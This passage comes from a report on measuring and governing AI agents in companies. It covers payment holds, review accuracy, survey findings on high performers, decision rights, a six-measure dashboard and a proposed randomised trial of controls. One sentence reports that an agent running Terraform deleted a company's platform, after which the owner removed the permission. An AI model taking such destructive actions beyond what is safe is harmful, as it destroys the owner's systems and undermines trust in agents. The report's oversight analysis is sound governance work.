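Given the $2,500 threshold, a company making $48,000 payments would have to recover about 95 per cent of the money lost to wrong payments before it could drop the gate without being worse off. It could recover less if its reviewers caught fewer mistakes. If they caught only 13.6 per cent, as Anthropic's testers did, recovering about 69 per cent would be enough.

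The share of mistakes recovered is roughly the chance of noticing a mistake in time multiplied by the chance that the reversal works. If a monitor notices 90 per cent of mistakes in time and 95 per cent of the reversals succeed, the company recovers 85.5 per cent. That would justify dropping the gate if its reviewers were as poor at catching mistakes as Anthropic's testers, but not if they caught 80 per cent.

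No published study measures both figures for a company's own payments. A trial could randomly assign routine payments to a human approver or to a 30-minute hold with a monitor. The researchers would plant wrong payments in both groups and intercept any that got through, before money moved. With 400 planted payments in the hold group, a measured recovery rate of 95 per cent would be accurate to within about two percentage points. The trial should also count staff time, late payments and correct payments that either method stopped.

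Cancelling a payment during a hold is easier to test than recovering it afterwards, which depends on banks and on how quickly the recipient spends the money. The company would need to test recovery separately with small real transfers to accounts it controls at other banks, and even those tests wouldn't cover a recipient who refuses to cooperate. Disclosed data needs no recovery test, because a company can't make an outsider forget a customer list. Actions that can't be reversed need a check or a firm limit beforehand, even if the company has good backups.

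## What organisations that make measurable progress do differently

Approvals, payment holds and backups all cost money, so a company needs to check whether its agents still save anything after paying for these controls, but many companies can't tell. *Global AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026), from the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, reports that organisations were rapidly expanding their use of AI early in the year, though relatively few had an established return on the investment. In KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026), conducted in April and May, only 26 per cent of 204 leaders of large US organisations said the operating costs of their AI systems were fully visible.

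### What counts as progress

The number of agents a company runs and the hours its staff spend using them measure activity. An agent that needs ten attempts to issue a refund generates more activity than one that succeeds the first time. Some companies are nevertheless testing incentives for "token-maxxing", or using as many tokens as possible, often with a leaderboard. An employee could top the leaderboard by having an agent rewrite the same report repeatedly. KPMG warns that rewarding use over outcomes can reinforce the wrong behaviour.

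Better measures are the number of tasks completed correctly, the cost of each one, the staff time saved after review, and the effect on earnings. Suppose a company's staff handle 1,000 refund requests a month without mistakes, each request takes six minutes, and staff time costs $60 an hour. The company then introduces an agent that costs $500 a month to run. Staff review each of its refunds for two minutes and spend 15 minutes correcting each of the 100 it gets wrong.

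| | Staff alone | Agent with review |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | 100 hours | 58 hours |
| Staff cost | $6,000 | $3,500 |
| Agent cost | None | $500 |
| Cost per correct refund | $6.00 | $4.00 |

The agent does all 1,000 refunds but saves only 42 hours, because reviewing and correcting its work takes the other 58.

Careless reviewers can make the cost look lower. If staff catch only 80 of the 100 wrong refunds, they spend less time on corrections, and the cost per correct refund falls to $3.78. But 20 refunds are still wrong, and if each later costs the company $50, the real cost is $4.80. The company therefore has to check a random sample of finished work, because the costs of unnoticed mistakes won't appear in its accounts as costs of the agent.

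Saved time doesn't automatically become profit either. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 80 per cent of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity. Only 37 per cent said it had contributed anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes (EBIT), about the same share as a year earlier. The 42 hours in the example raise earnings only if the staff use them for other valuable work or the company pays for fewer hours.

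### How McKinsey's high performers differ

McKinsey's survey ran from 4 May to 8 June 2026 and drew 1,719 respondents in 97 countries. Tinkoff and colleagues counted respondents as high performers if they attributed at least 5 per cent of their organisation's EBIT to AI and described its value as significant. Only 92 respondents, about 6 per cent, qualified, and that share had not changed since 2025. The researchers compared them with 1,429 others whose organisations used AI:

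| | High performers | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally redesigned workflows | Nearly 75% | 25% |
| Scaling software coding agents | 40% | 20% |
| Scaling other agents | 40% | 15% |
| Expect to raise AI spending by 10% or more | Over 50% | 36% |

High performers were also twice as likely to have a defined process for measuring what AI achieves. They were more likely to have decided how and when a person needs to check a model's output, and much more likely to be working to prevent unauthorised or unintended actions.

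Redesigning a workflow means changing its steps. A company that adds an agent to its old invoice process might keep the same steps, with the agent drafting each entry, a clerk checking it and a manager signing it. In a redesigned process, ordinary code could match invoices to orders, the agent could investigate only the mismatches, and a person could decide only cases such as a supplier's new bank account.

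With 92 high performers, the margin of error on their figures is up to about ten percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap in redesign. But redesign is far from a guarantee of success. The percentages and sample sizes imply that about 425 respondents came from organisations that had redesigned workflows, and that about 68 of them (16 per cent) were high performers, compared with about 2 per cent of respondents from organisations that had not.

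The answers are also hard to verify. The same person reported both the redesign and the 5 per cent of earnings credited to AI, and an enthusiast may exaggerate both. The survey covers every kind of AI, and most high performers were not yet scaling coding agents, so much of their reported gain may have come from other tools.

### What working agents looked like in 2025

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied agents more directly in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, then focused on the 86 survey responses that described systems in production or pilot use.

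Most of these agents had little independence. According to Pan and colleagues, 68 per cent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74 per cent relied mainly on people to evaluate their work. Employees made up 52 per cent of the agents' users and outside customers 40 per cent. Several teams said they released their agents internally first because mistakes did less harm there and more people could oversee the work.

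The agents often did supporting work that nobody had to wait for. One team's agent helped clinicians obtain approval from insurers, and another's helped engineers sort software incidents. Fifteen of the 20 systems could run in the background, some of them overnight. This makes it much easier to make time for review, since an insurance request that took the agent five minutes can wait another hour for a person to read it.

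Teams commonly measured an agent's benefit by comparing the total time a task took with and without it. Eighty per cent of practitioners had built their agents to raise productivity and 12 per cent to reduce risk. Pan and colleagues point out that risk reduction takes longer to measure. A team may therefore know that its agent is fast months before it knows whether the agent is safe.

The study describes working deployments well but can't establish why they worked, because it doesn't compare them with failed ones. A team whose agent failed may also have stopped it after ten steps. Participants volunteered, many came from the researchers' own networks, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas.

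### What has changed since

The figure of ten steps is probably out of date for coding agents, since automated reviewers now let them work through long tasks with few interruptions. Agents have also spread, at least in large companies. Tinkoff and colleagues found that the share of organisations scaling agents rose from 27 to 40 per cent in a year among those with revenue of $1 billion or more, but stayed at 22 per cent among smaller ones.

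Organisations seem to be moving human checks from agents' individual steps to their results. In KPMG's spring survey, 52 per cent of leaders planned to reduce the risk from agents by having a person validate outputs without overseeing each action, which was the most common plan.

Companies have become more cautious about removing human review altogether. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on two surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat. Respondents whose organisations used autonomous agents said whether those agents could change live systems based on automated tests, without human review. In July, 75 per cent already allowed some such changes or were working towards allowing them within a year. In August, 32 per cent already allowed them and 24 per cent planned to, a total of 56 per cent. The share expecting to keep human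 approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 per cent.

A change this large in one month is suspect because the August survey had 140 respondents, both groups were self-selected, and different people answered each time. Final purchasing decision-makers made up a larger share of the August group, but their figure also fell, from 88 to 61 per cent, so the different mix doesn't fully explain the drop. One possible reason for respondents' caution is that 61 per cent of those whose organisations tested AI before release had seen an agent or feature pass the tests and then fail in front of customers.

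The change was even sharper among technology companies, where the share barring autonomous decisions in some high-risk uses rose from 22 to 67 per cent in a single quarter, according to KPMG figures reported in *Autonomous AI Forces a Key Enterprise Architecture Choice* (Blake, 2026). KPMG's comparable figure across all industries was 49 per cent in the third quarter of 2026.

KPMG's (2026) sector figures for the second quarter come from only 100 US leaders in each of three industries, all from organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion. The survey results also vary implausibly from quarter to quarter. The share of organisations with agents deployed was 42 per cent in *Agent Deployment Accelerates as Organizations Build Confidence Through Early Wins* (2025), 26 per cent one quarter later in *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026), and 55 per cent the quarter after that. It is unlikely that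 more than a third of the companies with agents removed them in three months. The swings probably reflect who answered or how they understood the question, which could also explain part of the rise from 22 to 67 per cent.

In a Deloitte survey of 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries, reported in January 2026, only 21 per cent said their companies had mature governance for agents. Deloitte's examples of what the rest lack include clear boundaries between the decisions agents make and those people make, real-time monitoring, and audit trails of agents' actions. In September, EY (2026) reported that controls were not keeping pace with the use of autonomous systems. Deloitte, EY, KPMG and McKinsey all sell advice on using AI, so they benefit when a client believes it is behind.

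### Three companies' results

Individual companies publish few figures that cover both benefits and costs. In three of the cases described earlier, the reported results depend heavily on what the company counts.

In Alibaba's field experiment, the chats that the agent handled alone were about 65 per cent shorter, but they made up only 35 per cent of the total, and the chats that a person took over ran longer than usual. If all the chats would otherwise have been about equally long, the overall reduction was closer to 10 per cent. Average ratings fell by roughly 0.4 points out of 5. Alibaba may still have saved staff time, but reporting only the 65 per cent figure would have badly overstated the benefit.

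OpenAI's report that interruptions fell from 720 to three under automated review is a vendor's own figure, and it doesn't show how many tasks the agents completed correctly or what each task cost. Anthropic's figure for extra code changes under auto mode has a similar gap, since some of those changes may be wrong and take time to remove.

The owner of DataTalks.Club stopped letting agents run Terraform after one deleted his platform. He removed the permission that had led to the damage, which is more useful than banning agents or restoring their access with stricter instructions.

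Companies often scale back AI agents for reasons unrelated to accidents. Nearly half of the business leaders in KPMG's global survey had scaled back agents because the costs outweighed the benefits, according to Technology Magazine's *While AI Scales, Capabilities Are Tested* (2026). Dropping an agent that loses money is good management if the company has measured the loss. But a third of the leaders struggled to understand what their AI cost, so some may have dropped useful agents or kept expensive ones.

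### Practices that recur

Several practices appear in the surveys and in accounts of working deployments. No one has tested them separately, so the main argument for each is the problem it solves.

Deloitte found that successful companies tend to start with a narrow, low-risk task. A good first task is easy to check, easy to reverse and frequent enough to measure. Refunds for duplicate charges under $50 meet all three conditions. The payment system shows whether the customer paid twice, and a company that handles 50 of these refunds a day would have 1,000 results in under a month. An agent that negotiates two contracts a week would take nearly ten years to produce as many.

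Each agent also needs a named owner. When KPMG asked who was accountable for business decisions that AI informs or carries out, 34 per cent of leaders said a named senior executive, 32 per cent said the chief executive or executive committee, and only 14 per cent said the head of a business unit. Top executives can settle disputes and provide funding, but they won't notice that a refund agent has started misreading receipts. The head of customer service might notice, and should have the authority to pause the agent and change its instructions without waiting for a committee.

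Written decision rights say which decisions the agent makes alone, which need a person, which it may never make, and who can override it. For the refund agent they could fit on one page:

| Decision | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Refund a confirmed duplicate charge under $50 | Agent |
| Refund any other amount up to $500 | Customer-service employee |
| Refund more than $500 | Head of customer service |
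| Change the refund policy or the agent's permissions | Head of customer service and finance, never the agent |

Deloitte recommends building override powers and escalation paths into the software, so that they don't depend on people remembering a document. It cites the software company Atlassian, which recognised that unclear boundaries between AI and human decisions were causing bottlenecks. Many companies still lack such rules. A third of the leaders in KPMG's survey said that people overrode AI outputs case by case, without formal criteria.

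A baseline is a measurement of how well the work went before the company introduced the agent. An agent that gets 4 per cent of refunds wrong is an improvement if staff got 8 per cent wrong, but a serious decline if they got 1 per cent wrong. The company should record time, cost and errors for at least a month before launch, using the same definition of an error for staff and the agent. If it has already launched the agent, it can send a random tenth of requests to staff and compare the results.

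Finally, the company should widen the agent's authority in stages, each with a target set in advance, as it would after an incident. If staff check a random 300 of the agent's first 1,000 refunds and find no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 1 per cent, and the company could raise the limit from $50 to $100. Larger refunds may involve more complicated complaints, so the company should not assume that the old error rate applies to them.

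The evidence also stops applying when the agent changes. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept older models running alongside newer ones because upgrades could break its agents' workflows. A company that replaces the model should therefore return the agent to an earlier stage until it has passed the same checks again. Those checks should include supervised work on real cases, because many organisations saw failures after successful tests.

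### A short set of measures

A company doesn't need a large dashboard to tell whether an agent and its controls are working. Six figures cover most of what its owner has to know:

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Correct completion rate | Correct tasks as a share of a random sample of all tasks |
| Cost per correct task | Cost of the agent, review, corrections and losses, divided by the number of correct tasks |
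| Override rate | Share of reviewed decisions that a person changed or refused |
| Needless escalations | Share of escalated decisions that did not need a person |
| Missed escalations | Share of a random sample of unescalated decisions that did need one |
| Time to reversal | Time from a wrong action until the company has undone or offset it |

The override rate is the easiest measure to misread. If it falls from 6 to 2 per cent, the agent may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped paying attention. Suppose 7.5 per cent of decisions are wrong throughout. Reviewers who catch 80 per cent of the mistakes will override 6 per cent of decisions, while tired reviewers who catch 27 per cent will override 2 per cent. Planted mistakes can distinguish the two explanations, because the share that reviewers catch will fall if they have stopped paying attention, but not if the agent has improved.

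Organisations have to report needless and missed escalations together, because an agent that escalated everything or nothing would score perfectly on one of the two measures. Reviewers should again judge these cases without knowing what the agent decided.

Time to reversal should be measured from the wrong action. If staff discover a mistaken refund after 20 days and correct it in an hour, the customer has waited 20 days. The owner should look at the slowest reversals as well as the median, because a median of ten minutes can hide one supplier who waited six weeks for payment.

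None of these figures should become a target for individual reviewers. If a reviewer's bonus depends on the override rate, they will approve more work to lower it or find fault with good work to raise it.

### Do controls speed adoption?

Many consultants argue that controls help companies adopt agents faster. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) for the technology sector describes companies as treating governance "not as a constraint, but as a condition for sustainable scale". A plausible reason is that a manager who knows that an agent can't refund more than $50, and that someone can stop it within minutes, can approve its launch without first working out everything that could go wrong. Clear decision rights also reduce the need for meetings to settle each new case.

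The surveys are consistent with this argument. In McKinsey's survey, high performers use more agents than other organisations and do more to prevent unintended actions. In KPMG's *Global Tech Report 2026*, high performers reported an average return of 4.5 times their investment in digital technology, compared with 2 times across all organisations, and also led on governance.

But KPMG's comparison is partly circular. According to CIO Africa's *Tech Leaders Push AI From Pilots to Scale*, KPMG's high performers are organisations that lead in technology maturity, process maturity and value creation. A group chosen partly because it creates value will report higher returns whether or not its governance helped.

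Another explanation is that rich, well-run companies can afford both good controls and good agents. McKinsey's high performers were more than twice as likely as others to spend over 15 per cent of their technology budget on AI. Tinkoff and colleagues quote one of the researchers, Tara Balakrishnan, as saying that the high performers' advantage "cannot be reduced to budget", but the published comparison doesn't adjust for spending, company size or the quality of management. In KPMG's data, organisations under less cost pressure also reported better returns. But so did smaller firms, which suggests that if money matters, having money to spare matters more than company size.

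An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose there are 1,000 well-run companies and 1,000 badly run ones, and controls make no difference to success:

| | Well-run companies | Badly run companies |
|---|---|---|
| Have good controls | 80% | 20% |
| Succeed with agents | 60% | 10% |

Among the 1,000 companies with good controls, 800 are well run and 200 badly run, so 500 succeed. Among the 1,000 without them, only 200 succeed. A survey would find that companies with controls succeed two and a half times as often, even though the controls had no effect on their success.

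Causation could also run in the other direction, with companies adding controls because they already have many agents. A firm has little reason to write rules for high-risk decisions when it runs one experimental chatbot, but by the time it has 200 agents, it has probably had a few alarming incidents.

IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,667 senior executives between April and June 2026, and 75 per cent reported that governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026). Controls may still speed adoption overall, even if they delay individual actions. An agent that launches a month late and keeps running may do more work in a year than one that launches on time but is withdrawn after an accident. Some of the delays may also have stopped bad decisions.

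On the present evidence, companies with good controls tend to use agents more successfully, but nobody has shown how much the controls contribute. Controls that prevent large losses, such as spending caps, are still worth adopting even if they don't speed anything up. But companies should be wary of consultants who promise that a governance programme will pay for itself through faster adoption.

### A staged rollout that would settle it

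A large company could test the question by giving the same agent to 40 similar teams, such as regional customer-service offices. Every team would start with basic protections, including spending caps, backups and a way to stop the agent, and the agent would handle only reversible tasks. The company would randomly choose 20 teams to receive the fuller set of controls immediately: a named owner, written decision rights, an escalation path, monitoring and regular checks of the measures above. The other 20 would receive them six months later.

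The teams belong to one company and start in random order, so differences in wealth or management are unlikely to explain a large gap between them. All 40 teams should use the same model and change it on the same day. Otherwise, someone could mistake the effect of an upgrade for an effect of the controls.

The main result would be the share of each team's eligible work that the agent completes correctly after six months. This measures both adoption and quality, because a team scores low if it avoids the agent or uses it carelessly. If the share typically varies between teams by about 15 percentage points (one standard deviation), 20 teams in each group would be enough to reliably detect a difference of about 13 points. Detecting a five-point difference would take about 140 per group. The company should also record the cost per correct task, including the cost of running the controls, and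 how long each team took to start using the agent for a new kind of request.

If the teams with fuller controls completed more work correctly, controls would have helped adoption in that company. If they completed the same amount but had fewer losses, controls would be worth paying for as insurance, and the claim about speed would be wrong. If they completed less and lost just as much, the company should remove some of the controls. Other companies, including some with tight budgets, would need to repeat the trial, because controls that work in a rich company may fail in one that can't spare the staff to run them.
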